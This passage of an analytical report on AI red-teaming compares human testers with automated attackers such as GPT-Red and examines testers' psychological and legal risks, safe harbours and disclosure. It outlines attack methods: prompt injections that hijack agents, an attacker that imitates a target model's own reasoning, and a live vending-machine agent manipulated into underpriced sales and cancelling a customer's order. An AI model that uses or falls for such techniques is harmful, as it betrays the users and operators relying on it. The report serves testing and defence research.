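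*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's attacking model, gives a clearer example. A system prompt banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and ordinary code checked the replies. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the code counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A human reviewer would probably have seen that the rule was not meant to ban Chinese.

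Agents are even harder to judge from their replies alone. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that an agent's reply can appear to comply when the agent has done nothing, and that an agent can cause harm its reply never mentions.

The judge's errors produce more false successes as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a program makes 10,000 attempts, of which 10 really succeed, and the judge wrongly passes 1% of the failures. The program will report about 110 successes, and about 100 of them will be false. A tester who makes 50 attempts and reads every reply is much less likely to count a failure as a success. The program may also build its next attempts on the false successes and get better at producing replies that the judge wrongly passes.

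Wallace and colleagues added several checks to limit this. They rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content and only asked for a translation, since the answer would give an attacker nothing new. They also rejected jailbreaks that didn't look like plausible conversations, and injections that changed something a real attacker couldn't reach. People still had to check some results. When OpenAI reran a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which turned out on inspection to be a mistake.

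### Strengths and weaknesses

Programs are much cheaper per attempt than human testers. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven expert testers recruited through a specialist company worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. The hourly cost of about $139 is above most of the advertised contractor rates, presumably because it includes the company's fee. The testers submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 worked against at least one model, which comes to about $52 per successful strategy.

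A developer could easily afford that for a single campaign, but 100,000 working attacks to train a model on would cost more than $5 million at the same rate. OpenAI says it automates partly because human exercises can't produce enough varied attacks for training. Automation can also be expensive. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. That investment makes sense only for a developer that will reuse the attacker many times.

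People can be faster than automated attacks when they guess well. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on Crucible, a site where visitors solve hacking puzzles. The median manual solution took 1.5 minutes and the median automated one took 11.6 minutes. But few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve by hand in a minute or two, so the automated solutions include more of the difficult cases. The paper also reports that manual solutions were 5.2 times faster, although the ratio of these medians is nearly eight.

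Programs usually try more variations of an idea than people do. In one Crucible puzzle, a chatbot with access to a database had to keep one table secret. An automated session failed 613 times, more attempts than most people would make, before a request with a misspelt table name got the secret out. In another puzzle, a person got a secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as part of a riddle game.

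Automated attackers can try many variations without finding many different strategies. OpenAI found that they often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single model often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Training against several models with different weaknesses helped. When the researchers replayed attacks written for one of nine models against the other eight, many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each model.

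The evidence on whether programs can discover new attack techniques has changed since 2025. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search program found. But an early version of GPT-Red produced text that imitated the target model's own private reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it had already reached. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues say the idea was new when the program found it, although other researchers found it independently at about the same time. A program can therefore discover a new technique, at least when people have given it the goal and the setting.

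People are still better placed than programs to notice when a test needs a different goal or setting. Ahmad and colleagues cite GPT-4o's tendency to imitate users' voices as one example. Another comes from a test of an OpenAI agent by CAISI, the US government testing centre. According to OpenAI, CAISI's specialists found ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time, and a program testing only the model's replies would have missed it.

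People also have to judge harm when no reliable grader exists, though a technical answer may need a specialist.

Programs don't get tired or bored, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) warns that human-driven testing can be inconsistent. But an automated search can also give very different results from one run to the next. Saved attacks are the easiest to repeat, whether a person or a program wrote them, but they are a poor test of a defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, often measured against fixed sets of old attacks. Attackers who could adapt to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

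### Professionals against standard programs, 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated attacks with professional testers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to developers. The test used 240 forbidden requests from HarmBench against four defences built on a small Llama 3 model. Most of the testers had already worked on at least three leading language models before those models were released.

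The human testers could hold long conversations with the model, but each had at most 30 minutes per request. If the first tester had only partial success, a second started from scratch. A reviewer then checked any claimed jailbreak and could send the request to a third tester. GPT-4o made a final check. The automated attacks could send only one message each, although two of them had access to the model's internals, which the human testers didn't.

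Human testers clearly outperformed the automated attacks. On the three defences where Li and colleagues ran the programs themselves, the testers' success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of all six programs. The fourth defence, CYGNET, was available only through Gray Swan. Its developers had reported that automated attacks never succeeded, but Scale's testers broke it on 70.4% of the requests. The testers succeeded more often against CYGNET than against a related defence that programs broke more easily, so resistance to automated attacks did not guarantee resistance to people.

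The testers' advantage probably came largely from being able to converse with the model. About 92% of their successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, and a program allowed to do the same might have done much better. Li and colleagues warn against treating the result as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better, because the rules differed and human testing cost orders of magnitude more.

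In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested a model from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The testers lacked biological training and struggled to finish within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the limit and stopped testing after a total of 240 hours. People graded the answers because the automatic grader couldn't assess this material. The human success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six programs combined, but lower than the human rate on any of the HarmBench tests.

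### Automation on a puzzle site, 2025

Mulla and colleagues found the opposite in data from 1,674 people who attacked 30 Crucible puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. Each puzzle ended with a secret code, so the site could check exactly whether someone had solved it. People who used automation eventually solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

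Automation also did better on 25 of the 30 individual puzzles, so its higher overall success rate wasn't simply due to people using it on easier ones. On some puzzles, though, only one or two people used automation.

A person wrote or ran each program, so the comparison isn't a fair test of people against programs. Visitors who could automate an attack were probably more skilled or determined than those who couldn't. The classification may also have exaggerated the difference. Mulla and colleagues initially labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who tried a puzzle briefly and left would count as a manual failure. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and offers tools for automated red-teaming, so the company benefits from the result.

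The study is still good evidence that a skilled person should automate some kinds of attack, but weaker evidence that a program could replace that person.

### A contest crowd against a search program, 2025

Nasr and colleagues tried to make a closer comparison. They held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents through indirect prompt injection. Contestants could watch an agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know whether it had an extra defence. The scoring rewarded short attacks, which encouraged people to keep improving an attack after it worked.

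The researchers also ran an automated search on 29 of the same scenarios, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts. The search succeeded on 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries each. At least one contestant succeeded on every scenario.

The gap between the program and individual contestants was much smaller. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

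The crowd's perfect score is also partly due to its size, because a low chance of success adds up over many people just as it does over many attempts. The program ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several runs would have improved its score considerably. But the contestants didn't put the same effort into every scenario, so the individual scores may understate what the best of them could do.

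### GPT-Red and the 2026 results

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. In each round, the attacker gets a goal, such as stealing private data, and a place to put its attack, such as an email or part of a web page. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones.

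OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of Gray Swan's 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red, which had not trained on these scenarios, succeeded on 84% of them, compared with 13% for people. Wallace and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model without GPT-Red's special training. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human result when it wrote a single attack without practice, and did better when it could practise on the target.

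GPT-Red has also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After first attacking it in simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI's announcement describes the 84% and 13% as shares of scenarios, while the paper describes them as average attack success rates. If the human figure is an average over many contestants' attempts, it includes beginners and early drafts, whereas GPT-Red could discard its drafts and submit its best version. Nasr and colleagues had warned that measuring the average human attacker can make people look weaker than they are. Appen, which supplies human-made data to AI developers and so has an interest in human testing, objects that OpenAI has not published the graders or confidence intervals. Its main point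 is sound, and Wallace and colleagues also say the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people.

GPT-Red's training also focused on prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say it had less practice with jailbreaks, long conversations and attacks that use images. They do not compare it with people on the kind of long jailbreak that Scale's testers were good at.

### Why the studies disagree

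| Study | Task | People | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Get forbidden answers from small defended models | Professionals, 30 minutes per attempt, long conversations | Six standard attacks, one message each | People ahead by about 20 to 65 points on three defences |
| Mulla and colleagues | Extract a secret code in 30 puzzles | Site visitors of all levels, no fixed time limit | Programs run by visitors | Automation 69.5%, manual 47.6% |
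| Nasr and colleagues | Hijack agents in 29 scenarios | Contest crowd | One search, up to 800 queries per scenario | Crowd 100%, best individual 75%, program 69% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Hijack GPT-5.1 in contest scenarios | Attacks from a public contest | A specially trained attacker that could practise on the target | Program 84%, people 13% |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the task. Programs do well when success is easy to check, such as when the goal is to extract a secret code or trigger a forbidden action, because they get reliable feedback on each attempt. Jailbreaks about dangerous subjects are harder to score, and long conversations give the attacker many more choices to make.

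The studies' human testers also differed in skill. Scale used professionals, while the average Crucible visitor was much less skilled, and 41% of visitors never solved a puzzle. A program can easily beat an average that low, but not a crowd's best result.

Time limits and budgets are also hard to compare between people and programs. Thirty minutes is short for a professional, since the AI Security Institute's experts needed hours to break some well-defended models. A program's equivalent limit might be a number of queries or an amount of computing power. One older automated method makes 256,000 queries to produce a single short attack, while the best contestant in Nasr and colleagues' study needed as few as 50.

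Finally, the defences and the attack programs differed between the studies. Several defences in the earlier studies had been built or tested against known automated attacks, which put standard programs at a disadvantage compared with a person who had a new idea. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to a particular target.

I therefore expect that the 2025 finding that people outperform programs no longer holds for prompt injection in predefined scenarios.

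It may still hold for long jailbreaks, which GPT-Red's developers haven't tested. GPT-Red is also an internal model, so most companies have to use weaker attackers. The older results may be a better guide to those.

The older comparisons are harder to apply to current models. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4% of the time in the same contest scenarios, and every saved human attack from the contest failed. Replaying saved attacks doesn't test what skilled people would do if they could adapt to GPT-5.6. The universal jailbreak that AI Frontiers reported in August shows that the model still had weaknesses of another kind.

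### People find a failure and programs multiply it

Developers use both human and automated red-teaming. A person finds a new kind of failure and a program produces variations on it, as GPT-4 did with the prompts from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 testers. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper on attack success rates, reports that Anthropic similarly sees human red-teaming as a step towards automated, quantitative tests. The paper also calls manual work "critical" for finding new kinds of attack.

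Automated attackers can also learn from human attacks. Li and colleagues published 537 of their testers' successful conversations, without the models' replies or the most sensitive material, partly so that others could build automated attackers that hold conversations. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red responds well to a few examples or general advice about strategy. A tester with a promising idea could therefore give it to the program instead of writing every variation by hand.

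People also do much of the work in automated red-teaming, such as deciding which harms matter, choosing what the attacker may control, writing the judge's instructions and checking suspicious successes. *Render Before Reading* pooled attacks from people and two automated methods and replayed them against six models. Pooling makes sense when the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible, since it doesn't matter who or what found each one.

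The evidence that combining manual and automated testing works better than automation alone is weaker than the combined approach's popularity suggests. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining the two, but on Crucible, people who did so succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. People may have switched methods because they were stuck on a hard puzzle, which would make the combination look worse than it is. The study can't show which approach works better because people weren't randomly assigned to methods.

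### Whether human jailbreaking will become a small specialist trade

Automation could shrink the trade, first because it costs less. Some contractors try published techniques against a list of forbidden requests, which a program can do thousands of times. GPT-5.5 matched the human average on single prompt injections without special training, so a developer may not need to train its own equivalent of GPT-Red to replace some of this work. Self-play could also widen the gap between automated attackers and human testers, since the attacker practises on harder targets as the defending models improve.

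The labour market already shows signs of a shift toward automated red-teaming. Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson says that fewer people are able and willing to attack leading models, and developers want their salaried testers to write software. As models become harder to break, each successful attack by a human tester also costs the developer more.

One argument against replacing human testers with automated red-teaming is that each new tool, product or way of using a model can create failures that nobody has yet set a program to look for. CAISI's attack on OpenAI's agent needed people who understood both ordinary software and language models. Outside testers also provide a check on the developer, which the developer's own attacking model can't do, however good it is.

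Developers still pay human testers. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red, and Gray Swan opened a $300,000 contest three months after OpenAI announced the model. Developers may be paying partly for new attacks to train their programs on, but they still need people to write those attacks.

Mulla and colleagues compare automated red-teaming to the scanners that took over much of the routine search for flaws in websites. Companies still pay people to find flaws that those scanners miss, and Nasr and colleagues note that the best attacks on computer systems rarely come from algorithms alone. The comparison is imperfect because a language model, unlike an ordinary scanner, can propose new attacks.

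The trade seems more likely to become specialized than very small. Hourly work rewording known jailbreaks is the most exposed to automation, while people who can test a whole product, judge a technical answer or build a reliable grader should remain in demand. Their number will depend on whether new products create work faster than programs remove it, which none of these studies measured. Nor did any of them give skilled people and a trained automated attacker equal budgets for open-ended jailbreaks of a current model. That test would be the best evidence of how much human skill still adds.

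Automation could also make testers harder to train. Many of today's experts learned on weak chatbots that they could jailbreak within minutes, sometimes earning money as they improved. If programs take over the easy work, developers that want human experts may have to pay to train beginners who can't yet find anything a program would miss.

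## The psychological and legal risks testers bear

Automation may also leave people with the most unpleasant work. *Locating Risk* (2025) reports that as programs take over routine labelling, workers get more of the hate speech, accounts of trauma and simulated abuse. But researchers have measured distress in very few testers, so much of the evidence for psychological risk comes from interviews and comparisons with other jobs. People who test without a developer's permission face most of the legal risk. They can lose their accounts, and some material they might generate is illegal to create or keep.

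### Reading abuse and playing the abuser

A tester who gets a model to produce something vile then has to read it closely enough to rate it. Content moderators, who review posts for social media companies, do similar work, and their health is much better documented.

Unlike a moderator, a tester also writes one side of the conversation. Gillespie and colleagues describe how a tester poses as, say, a harasser or a sex trafficker, invents a plan that person might use, and then judges the result. Some testers first study real extremist groups to learn how their members talk. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". They argue that helping to create disturbing material may do a different kind of harm from viewing it.

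The harm they mean is moral injury, the guilt or shame people can feel after doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Testers know that nobody has been hurt, but a successful day's work may be a page of convincing racist propaganda that exists only because they asked for it skilfully. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done such work, wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that it takes "a deep emotional toll".

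Many testers never see upsetting material. Some trick a shopping agent into buying the wrong item, and even instructions for a dangerous experiment may be dull to read. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) distinguish testers who look for security flaws from those who provoke racist or sexist output in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a proposal for a research workshop. They expect the hazards to vary with the tester's employment too. The proposal contains no original data. It lists research questions, such as how organisations choose testers and which safeguards would protect them. Zhang, Milton and colleagues say that few researchers, if any, had yet studied red-teaming itself.

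### What researchers have measured in testers

The most direct measurements come from Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini to express this prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

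Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task. The ratings rose sharply, with an effect size of 1.08 (the average rise divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes). Negative feelings rose by a similar amount. Participants also thought less of their group's standing afterwards, but their own self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One of them described a pounding heart and found herself accepting the insults instead of contesting them.

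Yet 14 participants said the session was too short, and many felt empowered by protecting other people from biased AI. Testers can apparently find the work both upsetting and worthwhile.

The study has no control group of people who read the same insults without eliciting them, so it can't separate the effect of reading abuse from the effect of provoking it. The second survey came straight after the task, so it shows immediate distress and not lasting harm. No participant later reported sustained distress. The participants were also eliciting prejudice against themselves, which most paid testers don't do all day. But the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a company that doesn't screen its testers might see worse reactions.

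In two older studies, DeepMind asked paid workers to compare their task with similar ones that contained no harmful language. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 62.3% of the people who labelled toxic text said it had affected their well-being more. That figure uses each person's worst answer from repeated surveys, so it overstates how they felt most of the time. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), 120 people took part in pilots in which they tried to make a chatbot break its rules. None reported a worse effect than from ordinary tasks, but all except 14 said they hadn't seen any harmful language. The pilots therefore show that failing to break a model is not very distressing, but they provide little evidence about the effects of succeeding.

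*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI models, and interviewed 22. Only nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. Across the whole survey, people who spent more hours a week with harmful content tended to sleep worse, and hours of exposure accounted for about 13% of the variation in sleep quality (a correlation of 0.357). Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. The red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on such content, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40.

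In the interviews, one red-teamer described having to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn the language and then go through it with colleagues. Another liked working from a ready-made list of prompts because the ideas weren't their own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. This is the best first-hand evidence that playing the abuser is itself psychologically harmful, but it comes from a handful of people, and nobody has measured how common the feeling is.

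Later papers overstate this evidence. Pendse and colleagues cite *AURA* and press accounts as evidence that red-teamers report nightmares and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), though they also acknowledge that the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study felt positive about the task. The research community is also small. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote *AURA*, *When Testing AI Tests Us*, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, so the agreement among these four works is not independent confirmation.

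### What other jobs can tell us

The evidence on content moderators is better. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one international company, about 80% of its moderation staff. Nearly a quarter (24.4%) had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a moderator seen at a Barcelona hospital with PTSD linked to the work.

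Pendse and colleagues write that an earlier survey by Spence and others found moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of moderators. Spence and DeMarco give 34.6% for what appears to be the same research. The lower figure is more credible because Spence worked on the original survey.

Moderators' experience is a reasonable guide to how reading abuse affects testers. For the effects of acting it out, Pendse and colleagues cite studies in which US veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after allowing for how much violence they had seen. They also point to distress among slaughterhouse workers. These comparisons show that taking part in harm can be worse than witnessing it, but they involve real harm rather than the simulated harm of testing.

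A closer parallel is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman when she answered questions wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text, so a text conversation with a model could plausibly upset a tester. But the participants were hurting the woman, whereas testers are usually trying to get a model to help them do harm, and the study covered one session rather than months of work.

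### Whether the protections work

Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health resources for OpenAI's outside testers. Testers can only give informed consent if they know what they will see. Crowdwork platforms still have few built-in ways to help workers foresee or avoid upsetting tasks, according to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025). Staff can also misjudge the job. One person interviewed for *AURA* had expected it to be "really easy". A useful warning would describe the kinds of content and how often they come up.

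A right to refuse a task matters more than a warning, if testers can use it without penalty. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which students attacked image generators, participants could drop out at any time without consequences. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped early, and one person stopped ten minutes before the end. A contractor paid by the hour or the task usually loses income by refusing. Refusing a manager may be even harder for junior testers with as little power as those Ren and colleagues interviewed. The employer could prevent the contractor's loss of income by offering other paid work, as one person interviewed for *AURA* suggested.

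Limiting exposure has the best support, though the evidence is indirect. Distress among moderators rises with how often they see bad material, which is a good reason to cap testers' hours, but no trial has tested a cap on testers. Even a 45-minute session raised distress in Kim and colleagues' study. Moderators can also blur images or mute sound, but these tools are less useful to chatbot testers, who have to read the text carefully to judge it.

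Pendse and colleagues borrow other measures from professions with similar strains:

- Actors "de-role" after a performance to separate themselves from the character. A tester could use a separate account and persona for attacks, then log out and talk to colleagues about how the session felt.
- Managers of social workers can give each person a varied caseload. A red-team manager could likewise rotate testers between abusive content and other projects.
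- Some newsrooms have staff who look out for signs of distress among journalists and direct them to help. Former testers could do this for a red team.
- Moderators said they felt better about the work when they learned that it had helped someone, so a developer could tell testers which safeguards their findings had improved.

All of these are cheap and sensible, but nobody has shown that they work for red-teamers.

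The evidence on counselling is mixed. Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, and 48 of the 67 used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used well-being services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering) but not significantly less general distress. People who feel worse may be more likely to seek help, which would hide some of the benefit. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, so employers have good reason to keep counsellors separate from management. Low use of counselling is weak evidence that few people need it, as Gillespie and colleagues point out in discussing the 2023 DEF CON contest. Nobody used the on-call therapists there, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe.

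The longest study of preventive training, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that had developed the training and employed all the researchers. The sessions took place during paid time, and attendance was 80–90%. Average secondary trauma barely changed, from 21.1 on a 50-point scale in the first three months of employment to 21.2 after about a year. Burnout rose slightly. The company calls this encouraging, but the study had no control group and only 131 people were left in the data by the last stage. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological suitability. The stable scores could reflect good training, careful hiring, or the departure of people who were struggling.

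### Why outsourced testers are harder to protect

Gillespie and colleagues worry, based on the history of content moderation, that outsourced testers are hard to trace and protect. Social media companies first used their own employees as moderators, then moved the work to contractors with less job security, fewer benefits and few chances of promotion.

The difficulty arises because several companies split responsibilities that an ordinary employer would hold. The developer knows what the tester will have to read, the vendor or platform decides how much to disclose, and the tester's next job may be with a different vendor, so nobody has a record of the tester's total exposure. If symptoms appear months later, the project may have ended, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent the tester from describing it. A contractor may also lack health insurance. Pendse and colleagues mention a moderator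 who had to ask full-time coworkers for money to see her psychiatrist.

Content moderators do sometimes get redress for psychological harm. Spence and DeMarco report that a Spanish court found a moderator's mental illness to be work-related, and that Meta settled a case in which moderators accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. A tester bringing a similar claim would also have to show that material they had deliberately elicited was a hazard of the job and not their own choice.

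Gillespie and colleagues point out that monitoring testers' well-being can turn into surveillance, and that bad results increase an employer's legal risk, which may give employers a reason not to look for problems. Pendse and colleagues would prefer testers to organise across companies, as American screen actors do through their union. That union negotiates working conditions and provides health cover to members who work or earn enough. Pendse and colleagues also suggest that testers could discuss their feelings without breaching confidentiality. That may be right, but testers would find it difficult to explain why a session was upsetting without mentioning what the model did.

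The argument about outsourcing is persuasive, but it lacks data on testers. Existing surveys mostly reach people with better jobs, so they provide little information about testers paid by the hour or the task. In *AURA*, 77.6% of respondents were full-time employees and nearly all the rest were full-time contractors.

### Attacking a model without permission

A contract or a bounty gives a tester permission to attack a model within stated limits. Someone who does the same from an ordinary account usually breaks the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid bypassing safeguards.

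The most likely penalty is a ban. Developers' automated systems for finding abusive accounts can also catch researchers, as happened to the lab that OpenAI banned. A ban can end a study halfway through and makes it harder to check whether the developer has fixed a flaw.

Criminal law is a more remote threat for someone who only types into a chatbot. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 both punish unauthorised access to computers. Lawmakers wrote them with break-ins in mind, and persuading a chatbot to say something forbidden is not obviously a break-in. The risk rises if the tester obtains another user's data or gets an agent to enter someone else's system. The model's developer can't give permission on that owner's behalf. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the American law over good-faith security research.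 That policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a study of whether a model gives racist answers. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

### Material that is illegal to generate

Good intentions protect testers even less when the output itself is illegal. This affects people who test image generators or chatbots that can make images much more than people who test only text.

In the UK, creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without their consent has been a crime since 6 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026). A tester who uses a stranger's photograph to check whether a model will generate a nude image of that person could therefore commit an offence. Using a photograph of an adult who has agreed to the test would avoid that problem.

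Since 6 November 2026, it has also been illegal in England and Wales to possess or publish certain pornographic images, including those showing strangulation or adults pretending to be under 16. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the ban covers AI-generated images if a reasonable person would think they showed real people. It is a defence to prove a legitimate reason for having the image. Authorised red-teaming may well count as a legitimate reason, but a tester would be relying on a court to agree.

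Record-keeping then becomes a legal problem, because testers normally save the output and send it to the developer as evidence. Under the new offences, a file in cloud storage can count as possession and a private message as publication, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*. The legitimate-reason defence applies to both, but a freelancer who reports a flaw without being asked would find it harder to use than a contractor with written instructions.

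Sexual images of children are the hardest case. British law already made it a crime to create or possess them, even computer-generated ones, so a developer could not safely check whether its own model would produce them. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), but different parts of the Act took effect on different dates, so authorised testing may not have begun. The proposal also covered only named organisations. An independent tester should treat this category as off limits without written authorisation under a scheme that is in force.

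Since 29 June 2026, a company can be criminally liable for any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. A manager who orders an unlawful test could therefore expose the employer, as well as the tester, to prosecution.

### Safe harbours

Many researchers want developers to promise in advance that they won't punish honest testing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that the fear of bans and lawsuits was discouraging independent safety research. They proposed two commitments:

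- Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws.
- Under a technical safe harbour, the developer also protects such researchers from having their accounts suspended. It could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vet them, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

The technical part matters because a promise not to sue does little for someone who can no longer log in. It is also harder to carry out, because anyone can claim to be a researcher, and the models that Tech Against Terrorism tested already accepted that claim far too readily. Outside vetting would solve much of this problem, but it would favour people at universities over hobbyists, who have found many of the best-known jailbreaks.

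Neither commitment can make a crime legal. A developer can waive its own claims but not those of another company whose systems an agent has entered, and it can't permit anyone to create illegal images.

In 2025 Longpre and colleagues extended the proposal with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and include legal protection, and a way to pass reports to every developer affected. Shared reporting suits jailbreaks well because a technique that works on one company's model may work on another's. At present, a tester who finds such a technique may have to report it separately to each company, under different rules.

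Companies have only partly adopted such protections. In January 2026 HackerOne published a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's private bounties also give testers permission, but they limit who may take part and what testers may attack, which makes them closer to hiring than to a general protection for independent research.

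### Whether to publish a jailbreak

Developers worry mainly that independent testers will publish what they find, which could let others copy a technique before the developer has fixed it.

In 2022, Anthropic considered whether to release the attacks its crowdworkers had written. Ganguli and colleagues set out the arguments on each side. Other researchers could use the data to build classifiers and study how attacks work, and few could afford to collect their own, since paying the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000. But someone could also use the data to train a deliberately harmful model or find weaknesses in products already in use. The material might upset readers, and critics might pick out the worst examples to embarrass the company. Anthropic published the attacks after removing personal information that its filter had detected.

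That decision was reasonable for amateur attacks on early models, but it is a poor precedent for a working universal jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, because a single copied technique could do serious damage.

If testers can never publish their findings, a developer can ignore their reports, and users can't learn that the product is unsafe. Mindgard said it published its attack on Claude only after Anthropic had failed to answer. Conventional software security addresses this problem through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after an agreed period. The same approach would work for most jailbreaks if the tester published the type of attack, the models affected and the success rate but withheld the prompts. For the most dangerous subjects, publishing even the type of attack may reveal too much, so an independent body such as the AI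 Security Institute could confirm the finding instead.
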